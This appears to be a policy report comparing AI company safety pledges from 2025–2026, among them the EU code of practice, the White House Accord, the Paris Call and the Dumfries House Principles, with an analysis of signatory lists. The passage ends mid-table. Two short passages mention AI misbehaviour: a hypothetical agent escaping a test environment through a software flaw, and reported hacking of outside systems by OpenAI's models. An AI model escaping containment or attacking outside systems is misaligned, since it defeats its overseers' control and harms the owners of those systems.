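A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has to obey the AI Act whether or not it signs the code. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Signing gives a company a ready-made way to show that it complies.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says a company that does not sign the code has to report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how they satisfy the Act. One way to do this is a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

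If two companies test their models equally well but only one has signed the code, the other will probably have more to explain to the AI Office, even though its models may be just as safe. The office will mainly check whether the signatory is doing what the code describes, but the non-signatory first has to persuade the office that its different approach meets the same legal duties.

Kroet (2025), in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny. He also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American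 companies to sign. "Forcing" seems too strong, since Meta refused and continued to operate in Europe, but the Commission did give companies good reasons to sign.

A company that signs the code still has to carry out its measures. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was an adequate tool for showing compliance, which made it safer to rely on.

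The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models for the first year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) said the Commission could demand information, gain access to models or order a recall from 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) confirmed that day that the powers had taken effect. The Commission can currently enforce the rules only against newer models, because those already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2027.

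### Which companies the code is for

The code has three chapters, and a company can sign some of them without the others.

| Chapter | Which companies it concerns | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models | Document their models |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Safety and Security | Providers of the most advanced models | Manage systemic risks |

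"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only the code's Safety and Security chapter covers roughly the same topics as the Seoul commitments, and the Commission describes it as relevant to a "small number" of companies.

Most of the companies on the list may therefore have no frontier model. A company without a systemic-risk model can still sign the safety chapter, but it must then specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The Commission's list doesn't show which companies have done this. The code is also open to a "potential future provider", so a signatory need not have released any model.

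Because of these rules, the EU list covers a much wider group than the leading developers. It includes OpenAI and Google, but also Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work. The White House list of September 2023 was similarly broad.

### How the list has changed

To join, a company sends the AI Office a form signed by someone with the authority to commit the company, such as a senior executive. The European Commission then publishes the company's name if the company agrees. The Commission says a company may withdraw its signature at any time. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments include an explicit right to withdraw.

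The Commission published the first 26 names on 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's rules for these models began to apply. It asked companies that already had a model on the market to sign by then, but others could sign later. Dated copies of its web page show how the list has changed since:

| Date of copy | Names | Added since the previous copy | Gone since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|---|
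| 4 August 2025 | 26 | | |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None | None |

These figures leave out xAI, which the Commission mentions separately on every copy because it signed only the safety chapter.

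The list grew from 26 names to 28, but it had also lost one by then. The August 2025 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Re-AuditIA, while the April 2026 copy has re-inventa instead. The names are similar, so this may be one company that changed its name. If so, eight companies have left the list since it began; otherwise, nine have.

The new names had probably appeared by early February, when the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories. That matches the 28 names in the April copy plus xAI.

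The Commission says it updates the list continuously as it confirms signatures, but its page has no log of changes like the one for the Seoul list. A reader can only compare copies of the page, and the copies leave a gap of three and a half months during which the eight names disappeared, either on the same day or one at a time. All eight were gone by 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

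The European Commission still listed the same 21 names, plus xAI, on 9 September. No later change is apparent, although a company could have joined or left during the autumn without an announcement.

### Why eight names disappeared

The Commission does not appear to have publicly explained the removals. The companies may have withdrawn, which they were free to do. Some may have closed or changed their names. The AI Office may also have checked the list before enforcement began and found that some signatories neither offered a general-purpose model nor planned to.

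A company missing from the shorter list may still be a signatory. The Commission lists only companies that agree to be named, so one of the eight could have asked it to take down its name without withdrawing its signature. A missing name is good evidence that the company was removed from the public list, but weaker evidence that it has left the code.

Accexible, the easiest of the eight to identify, is apparently AcceXible, a start-up in Bilbao that works on detecting cognitive decline. *A novel speech analysis algorithm to detect cognitive impairment* (2024), a study of Spanish speakers published in *Frontiers in Neurology*, has a co-author from the start-up. Biocat, an organisation that promotes the life sciences in Catalonia, reported that AcceXible had raised €800,000 to expand abroad.

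That is far too little to train a frontier model. A company with a medical product of this kind is also more likely to use AI for one task than to supply a general-purpose model to others. If so, the code was of little use to it, because the code helps companies meet duties that this company did not have. This would explain its departure, whether the company or the AI Office made the decision.

It is unclear what the other seven do. Some have names that suggest legal or security services, though that is weak evidence. None is known for training advanced models.

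The timing suggests that the removals had a common cause. At most one company left the list in its first eight months, and then eight left in less than four. As enforcement approached, the AI Office may have checked who was eligible, or small companies may have reconsidered a commitment they had made when nobody could enforce it. The Commission was also in closer contact with signatories by then, through a taskforce of signatories that the AI Office had set up in February to help them apply the code consistently. The group held its fourth meeting on 17 July, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

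However, Dweve and Open Hippo, which are also little known, stayed on the list, and AI Studio Delta joined it. Perhaps these companies have models that qualify or plan to build them. The Commission has given no explanation, so a clean-up is only a plausible guess.

The list shrank by a quarter, from 28 names to 21, in the months before the rules became enforceable. The totals alone give the wrong impression of what happened at the frontier, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were all on the first list and were still there thirteen months later.

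A company that dislikes a future revision of the code could also leave by declining to sign it, without withdrawing its original signature. The AI Office plans to review the text at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version.

### Meta's refusal

Meta is the most prominent American developer that did not sign. It announced its decision before the Commission published the first list. Kroet reported that Meta thought the code would hold back innovation and said Europe was on "the wrong path on AI".

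The Commission held that Meta still had to comply with the Act, but by other means, which would involve additional reporting and possible scrutiny.

Google had similar worries and signed anyway. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". A signature therefore doesn't prove that a company likes the code, and Google's opinion may be closer to Meta's than a reader would guess from the list.

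Meta joined the Seoul list in 2024 but did not sign the EU code, which makes this a non-renewal. The case is unusually clear because the company publicly announced its decision not to sign and gave reasons.

Meta later signed a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which helps companies comply with a separate duty to mark and label such content. That code had 266 signatories as of an 18 November update (European Commission, 2026). A report that Meta "signed the EU's AI code" may therefore be correct even though Meta did not accept the safety chapter of the general-purpose code. By contrast, Amazon and IBM signed the general-purpose code but are not on the list for the labelling code.

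Meta also signed the White House Accord in September 2026, as did xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta is evidently willing to make some safety commitments, though no EU regulator oversees the Accord.

On 30 November 2026, the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming release of its Muse AI agent in the EU (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*). Unless Meta signs the code of practice before the release, it will have to show by other means that the model behind the agent meets the AI Act's requirements.

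### xAI's partial signature

xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter and left out the other two. In a post on X at the end of July 2025, the company said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code very harmful to innovation. It called the copyright provisions an overreach.

The Commission accepted the partial signature and has since kept a note on its page saying that xAI must show compliance with the transparency and copyright rules through "alternative adequate means". xAI is in the same position as Meta on those two subjects.

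xAI signed the code's chapter on severe risks but not the whole code. A count of companies that accepted the whole code should therefore leave it out, as the Commission's main list does, but a count of companies that made commitments about severe risks should include it. For the second count, xAI's partial signature matters more than the full signature of a company with no advanced model, though the layout of the Commission's page suggests the opposite.

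xAI's choice also shows that its objection was narrower than Meta's. Both companies complained about the effects on innovation, but xAI separated the safety measures from the rest and accepted them. Meta could have done the same and did not. One possible reason is that Meta objected to the safety chapter itself, although its stated criticism was of the code as a whole.

### The Frontier Model Forum

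The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body where AI developers work together on safety research and share information about risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023, five days after making their White House commitments. Founding it was a step towards keeping their promise to share information about risks.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, which brought its membership to six. All six had been among the seven companies in the first White House round. The seventh, Inflection AI, was not a member of the Forum.

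The Forum's founders limited membership to companies that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to making them safe, and were willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that go beyond the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks.

The Forum cannot have applied that definition strictly for long, since it had six members by 2024 and they could not all have had the best model. The condition still makes membership better evidence of frontier development than a place on the EU list, because the EU accepts companies that have no frontier model and may never build one. Membership is weaker evidence of safety, because the Forum is made up of the companies it would have to judge, and "strong commitment" is vague enough to cover quite different levels of effort.

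A company's absence from the Forum is harder to interpret. xAI was not one of the six members in May 2024, although it was training large models and signed the Seoul commitments that month. It may not have applied, or the members may not have wanted it. Membership also involves working with competitors, and a company could dislike that for reasons unrelated to safety.

The announcements of 2023 and 2024 show when the six companies joined, but checking whether all six are still members requires a list that someone keeps up to date. For example, press coverage of the EU's list in August 2025 gives 26 names, but a year later the Commission's own page no longer included several of those companies. It still included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

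## The pledges of 2026

The four pledges of 2026 are harder to track than the EU's code. Only the White House Accord and the Paris Call came with official lists of companies. The Indian government does not appear to have published a full list for the New Delhi commitments, and the Dumfries House Principles have no public list.

### New Delhi: usage data and languages

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Company leaders joined Prime Minister Narendra Modi on stage to mark the agreement, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

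One of the companies' two promises is to study how people use their AI systems and publish anonymised totals. India's electronics ministry wants the data as evidence on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). A company might publish, for example, the share of its Indian users who ask for help with programming and how that share changed over a year. The Sunday Guardian reported that companies could share the data directly or through international collaborations.

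The other promise is to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages and cultures. A model might answer a question about crop disease well in English but badly in Maithili, and a test in English would not reveal the difference. Companies and governments are to build datasets and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for languages that existing tests cover poorly. Each company can choose its own methods, so two companies could test the same language and get results that aren't comparable.

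*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the language promise the first of its kind, though nonbinding, and credited years of research and advocacy for it. *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, says that companies should publish their findings under the usage promise by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027.

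Neither promise deals with severe risk. Testing in more languages could improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. But a company could keep both promises and still release a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. The word "frontier" in the title therefore refers to the companies and their models, not to the dangers that the Seoul commitments covered.

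The summits had gradually moved away from those dangers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, they started with the existential risks of frontier AI in 2023, broadened their scope in Seoul and Paris, and focused on AI's real-world impact in New Delhi.

The list of companies has to come from secondary sources. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), a news agency report from the day of the announcement, refers to "leading frontier AI companies and India's domestic innovators". The Asia Group gives eleven names:

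- Global companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Indian companies and projects: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket

Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine of the eleven signatories listed by The Asia Group, which is the only source for the other two, Amazon and Cohere. The lists don't contradict each other, because both give their names as examples. The Asia Group also prints Anthropic's name twice, perhaps in place of a twelfth company. Cohere's participation is plausible because its research arm launched models for more than 70 languages at the summit.

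Mistral AI, Nvidia and xAI are on neither list. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech at the summit, but it is unclear whether the Indian government asked the company to sign.

The commitments are also easy to confuse with the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which appeared two days later. The Declaration is an agreement between 88 or 89 countries and international organisations (reports differ), including the United States and China. China's endorsement does not mean that any Chinese company made the two promises.

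### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence began at Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code a year earlier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, when they sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped win their support.

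This account comes from Semafor and Politico, whose reporting Stan summarised. Their sources were anonymous, but Semafor had three and Politico had five, so the outline is probably right even if some of the same people spoke to both. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

On 29 September, about a week after the dinner, Trump gave a lunch for technology executives at the White House and the companies agreed to the Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The one-page Accord began as a draft by one of the signatories, whereas independent experts wrote the EU's code.

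Some sources, including LaCasse and Londono (2026), call the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono's piece, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Both names refer to the same agreement, so it counts as one pledge.

The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", in the words that Basu quotes. It gave no dates for them in September. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with Trump's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out:

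| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside audit | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
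| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The layers are meant to back one another up. Suppose a company's internal standard requires staff to watch any AI agent that can reach the open internet. If an engineer runs an agent unsupervised, the monitoring team should notice. If the team misses it or doesn't report it, the auditor may find it, and the board committee can then ask the executives what went wrong.

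The December statement leaves open details that will affect how well this works. The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The board meeting is only an aim. The companies have to announce only the roadmap, so they could apparently meet the other deadlines without telling the public, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether they had.

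LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which seems more accurate because neither the White House nor the companies have announced a penalty.

The December list has the same six signatories as the September one, but xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, appears under SpaceX's name.

### Microsoft and Amazon at the lunch

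Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch. Neither company signed the Accord, and neither appears to have given a public reason.

A general dislike of safety pledges is an unlikely explanation, because both companies are on the White House, Seoul and EU lists, and Microsoft later signed the Paris Call. People from both companies also helped develop the Dumfries House Principles.

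The companies were present but did not sign, and they had still not signed by early December. There is no evidence that they disliked the auditing provisions or that they didn't want to sign a text a competitor had drafted.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty political leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

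Stanciuc lists ten companies that signed:

- United States: Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Europe: Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Mistral AI and Synthesia
- Elsewhere, or on both sides of the Atlantic: Cohere, Hugging Face and Sakana AI

The Dutch government's copy of the list leaves out one name, Sakana AI. The list is broader than the Accord's, and being on it is weaker evidence that a company trains frontier models. It includes Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, Black Forest Labs, which is known for image generators, and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models.

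Macron said the signatories' priorities were to improve independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, share alerts about serious incidents, and give developers more responsibility for what they build. The companies also promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems.

Sharing alerts could be useful even without enforcement. If one company's AI agent escaped from a test environment through a flaw in widely used software, an early warning would let other developers fix the flaw before their own agents found it. A company might hesitate to admit such an incident if its competitors stayed silent, which is a good reason for a joint promise.

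The promise of outside testing is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate". The Call also has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, whereas the Seoul commitments at least required each company to set its own limits and publish them by a fixed date.

Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI did not sign, and it is unclear whether all five had the chance. Google and Meta had signed the Accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make some safety promises. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the American government also stayed out. That may have influenced some American companies, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft still signed.

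### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026, when King Charles III hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace. Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar and people from Anthropic had attended the September meeting at Dumfries House, the headquarters of the King's charity.

Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and people should always stay in control of it, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Developers should deal with unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". Other principles concern the environment, fulfilling work and the fair sharing of AI's benefits. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans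 should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

The principles therefore cover severe risk, unlike the New Delhi pledges. But it would be difficult to show that a company had broken one of them. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, if the company is willing to say so, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a chatbot is honest by design. The organisers may not see this as a problem, since the Ditchley Foundation says the aim was to frame values and limits, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

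Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says outright that the principles carry no list of signatories. The King's charity thanked everyone who had contributed but named no companies, in a statement by D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*. Other accounts name companies but differ on what those companies did:

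| Account | Companies named | Their role |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Foundation | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and unnamed others | Contributed to the principles |
| The Straits Times | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and unnamed others | Helped to develop the principles |
| ABC News | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI | Attended the publication |
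| Faisal | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Agreed to the principles |
| LaCasse, citing the BBC | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Signed |

Ditchley's description deserves the most weight because Ditchley ran the talks. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the process, so a company could have contributed to the text, disagreed with part of the final version and attended the reception without signing.

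It is even harder to say who stayed out. None of these accounts names Meta or xAI, but either could be among the "other major technology companies" that Ditchley mentions.

### The dispute over pledges without penalties

People who defend these pledges often call them a start. Zuckerberg called the Accord a start and described it as one "that the whole industry could come to". Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, also called it a start. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar view from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign that New Delhi produced any commitments at all.

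Opinions differ on what should follow the Accord. Russell hopes for binding international agreements under which governments ensure people's safety. Zuckerberg said only that the Accord need not be the last thing the companies do. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, seemed content with the Accord as it was and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Accord had no dates when the companies signed it, but it gained five in December, about nine weeks later. This is the best evidence for its supporters. A stricter text might have taken much longer to negotiate or lost some of the signatories. Meta's record supports that worry, since the company turned down a detailed code in Europe and then drafted a short one in Washington. Londono considers the Accord in many ways a positive step and presents it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds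 that it leaves other questions unanswered.

The Accord has no penalties, and Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's rules, under which the same companies face fines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that people in New Delhi had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors", but that none of these subjects reached the official outcome.

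The critics gained another argument on the day of the signing, when, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The internal monitoring team that the Accord requires might not have helped, because the executives had apparently already been warned. The auditor and the board committee could make warnings harder to ignore, but the companies have not said what must happen if an auditor finds a serious fault.

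The lack of shared limits is a separate problem from the lack of penalties, and possibly a worse one. Suppose two companies test whether their models help amateurs with a dangerous laboratory task. One company forbids the release of any model that doubles the amateurs' success rate, while the other forbids release only if the rate rises tenfold. A model that triples the rate would be too dangerous for the first company to release but acceptable to the second, and an auditor could truthfully report that both had followed their own rules.

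Fines alone would not fix this, because the cheapest response for a company fined for breaking its own standards would be to loosen them. A shared limit would remove that option, but the companies would first have to agree on a number, and none of the four pledges contains one.

The supporters' argument about breadth also has a weakness. An accord that the whole industry could accept should have been acceptable to Microsoft and Amazon, which had senior people involved. A government also doesn't need developers' signatures to make them all follow a rule. Meta has to obey the EU's AI Act even though it rejected the code. The case for a light pledge is therefore much stronger where no law is coming soon, as in Washington in 2026, than where one is already in force.

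The critics are right that, as the pledges are written, a company could break most of them with little consequence beyond embarrassment. The supporters' claim is about what the pledges will lead to, and their one good example so far is the December deadlines, which were not yet due when the White House announced them.

### Why a company may be missing from a new list

A company may be absent from one of these lists simply because the convener didn't invite it. India wanted its own developers beside the global ones, so the New Delhi list includes Sarvam AI and Soket, which had no obvious place at a White House lunch for American companies. Microsoft and Amazon are unusual because reporters saw who was in the room. For most other companies absent from the 2026 lists, it isn't known whether they were invited.

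A pledge's text can also affect which companies sign it. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and has no chatbot to rival ChatGPT, so it would have had less to publish about how people use its AI. That might explain why it is missing from the New Delhi lists, though Nvidia has not said so. The effect is clearer with Meta, which gave its reasons for rejecting the EU's code and whose chief executive drafted the Accord. Its different decisions in Brussels and Washington probably had a lot to do with what each text required.

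The third possible explanation is timing. A large company's lawyers and board may need more than a week to approve a new promise, and if the convener publishes the list on the day of the ceremony, it will leave out any company that is still deciding. The Paris Call stayed open to new endorsements, which let those who decided later join, whether or not that was the reason. Delay becomes a less convincing explanation as the months pass. Microsoft and Amazon had nine weeks between the lunch and the December statement, and the number of signatories was still six.

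## Comparing the lists: how many names carried over

Five of the lists are complete enough to compare name by name: the White House, Seoul and EU lists, the Accord and the Paris Call. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies on all five. The comparison leaves out the New Delhi commitments and the Dumfries House Principles because neither has a full official list.

### Which companies are on which lists

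The White House column combines all three rounds, and the Seoul column includes the four companies added in 2025. The EU column follows the European Commission's page as of 9 September 2026. The six Accord companies are those listed in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Paris Call column includes the ten companies on the list that the Prime Minister of Canada published, but not the four civil society groups on it.

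| Company | White House | Seoul | EU code | Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| Mistral AI | | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
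| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| xAI | | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | |
| Inflection AI | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Black Forest Labs | | | Yes | | Yes |
| Domyn | | | Yes | | Yes |
| Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Yes | | | | |
| 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | | Yes | | | |
| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | | | Yes | | |
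| Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | | | | | Yes |
| **Number of companies** | **16** | **20** | **22** | **6** | **10** |

The five lists contain 42 different companies, and 28 of them are on only one list. Cohere, a Canadian company, is on every list except the Accord, which only American companies signed. Mistral AI is on every list except the two from the White House.

The lists name some companies differently. The White House's December statement on the Accord lists xAI under SpaceX, so comparing spellings alone would make it look as if xAI had left and a new company had joined. METR's list of safety frameworks uses "Google DeepMind" where the Seoul roster has "Google". After allowing for such differences, METR accounts for the same twenty Seoul signatories as the table.

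### Calculating the two rates

The carry-over rate is the share of one roster's signatories that also appear on a later roster. The newcomer share is the share of the later roster that was not on the earlier one:

- Carry-over rate = companies on both rosters ÷ companies on the earlier roster
- Newcomer share = companies only on the later roster ÷ companies on the later roster

The two figures don't have to add up to 100%, because they divide by different totals.

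Ten of the sixteen companies on the White House roster (62.5%) are also on the Seoul roster: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

The other ten of the twenty companies on the Seoul list (50%) are newcomers: 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

Overall, 62.5% of the names carried over, but the share varied widely between White House rounds. All seven companies from the first round joined the Seoul list, but only three of the eight from September 2023 did, and Apple did not. The gap between the first two rounds fits their difference in scope.

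The same method gives these results for the other comparisons:

| Earlier roster | Later roster | Carried over | Carry-over rate | Newcomers | Newcomer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House (16) | Seoul (20) | 10 | 62.5% | 10 | 50% |
| Seoul (20) | EU code, with xAI (22) | 9 | 45% | 13 | 59% |
| Seoul (20) | Accord (6) | 6 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| Seoul (20) | Paris Call (10) | 5 | 25% | 5 | 50% |
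| First White House round (7) | Accord (6) | 4 | 57% | 2 | 33% |

Whether a company counts as a newcomer depends on which earlier list is used for comparison. Nvidia and xAI are newcomers when the Accord is compared with the first White House round, but both had already made the Seoul commitments. Two of the Paris Call's five newcomers, Black Forest Labs and Domyn, were already on the EU list.

### The length of the later list

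All six Accord signatories had made the Seoul commitments, so the White House drew its entire list from the Seoul group. These six make up 30% of Seoul's twenty companies, the highest carryover rate possible for a list of six. A reader who saw only that rate might wrongly conclude that the White House had lost most of the Seoul group.

The Paris Call has ten companies, so at most 50% of the twenty Seoul companies could have carried over to it, and 25% did. The EU list has 22 names, so all twenty Seoul companies could have carried over, and 45% did. The Accord's rate was lower, at 30%, but that was the highest rate possible for a list of its size.

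The newcomer share is therefore more useful for short lists. It shows that no company from outside the Seoul group signed the Accord, while half of the Paris Call's signatories came from outside that group.

### Who could have signed

The 30% for the Accord also counts companies that probably had no chance to sign, such as Zhipu.ai in China and Naver in South Korea. No published rule appears to limit the Accord to American companies, but it seems reasonable to treat it as an American list. All six signatories are American, and *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) described the executives at the signing as leaders of "the nation's premier artificial intelligence firms".

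Eleven of the twenty Seoul companies are American. Six of them (55%) signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other five are Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic and Microsoft.

Even this correction depends on leaving out Cohere, which is Canadian. Infosecurity Magazine grouped it with Europe's Mistral AI, but the Biden White House counted it as American. Including Cohere as an American company gives 6 ÷ 12, or 50%.

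Of the eight Seoul companies known to have been at the White House meeting, six (75%) signed. The other two were Amazon and Microsoft, whose attendance Stan reported. However, press reports may not have named every guest, and the White House may have invited the companies it expected to sign. The 55% figure is better for most purposes because it depends only on where companies are based.

American companies on the Seoul list signed the Paris Call at about the same rate as the others. Three of the eleven American companies signed it (27%), as did two of the other nine (22%).

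More surprisingly, seven of the eleven American companies (64%) signed at least the safety chapter of the EU code, compared with two of the other nine (22%), Cohere and Mistral AI. The remaining seven non-American companies, all from Asia and the Middle East, are on none of the three later lists.

The lists don't establish that Asian and Middle Eastern companies have lost interest in safety pledges. The later conveners were American or European, and it isn't known whether they invited any of the seven. Some of the seven may also have no plans to offer models in the EU. A fair carry-over rate for the code would exclude those companies, but no public list identifies them.

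### Why a low carry-over rate does not mean that companies left

The carry-over rate is the share of a pledge's signatories that also joined another pledge. It differs from an exit rate, which would be the share that withdrew from the pledge.

A company can remain in one pledge without signing the next. Only two of the six Accord companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call six weeks later, a carry-over rate of 33%. The other four, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, were still signatories of the Accord in December, when the White House published the Accord's deadlines.

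The Seoul list supports the same conclusion. Its carry-over rates to the three later lists range from 25% to 45%, but the update log of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* records no removals. Eleven of the twenty companies are on at least one of those lists. The other nine are Inflection AI, Magic and the seven from Asia and the Middle East.

A list can also lose names while the carry-over rate stays the same. The same nine Seoul companies, including xAI, were on the EU list in August 2025, April 2026 and September 2026, so the rate was 45% each time. Eight other names disappeared between April and August 2026, but those removals lowered only the newcomer share, from 69% in April to 59% in September.

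A company that carried over from one list to the next may no longer be active. Inflection AI, for example, is on both the White House and Seoul lists but is now a dormant signatory.

The pledges also differ in their commitments. Government.nl's copy of the Paris Call commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that prefers to set its own standards could reasonably sign the Accord but not the Call and still keep every promise it made in Seoul.

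Some carry-over rates may change even if no company changes its mind about the earlier pledge. When the Seoul list first appeared in May 2024, it included nine of the fifteen companies on the White House list, a rate of 60%. Apple then joined the White House list and Nvidia joined the Seoul list, raising the rate to 62.5%. The Paris Call's rate could rise in the same way if more companies endorse it.

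### How much one company matters

These lists are so short that one company can move a rate by several percentage points:

| Roster used as the total | Effect of one company |
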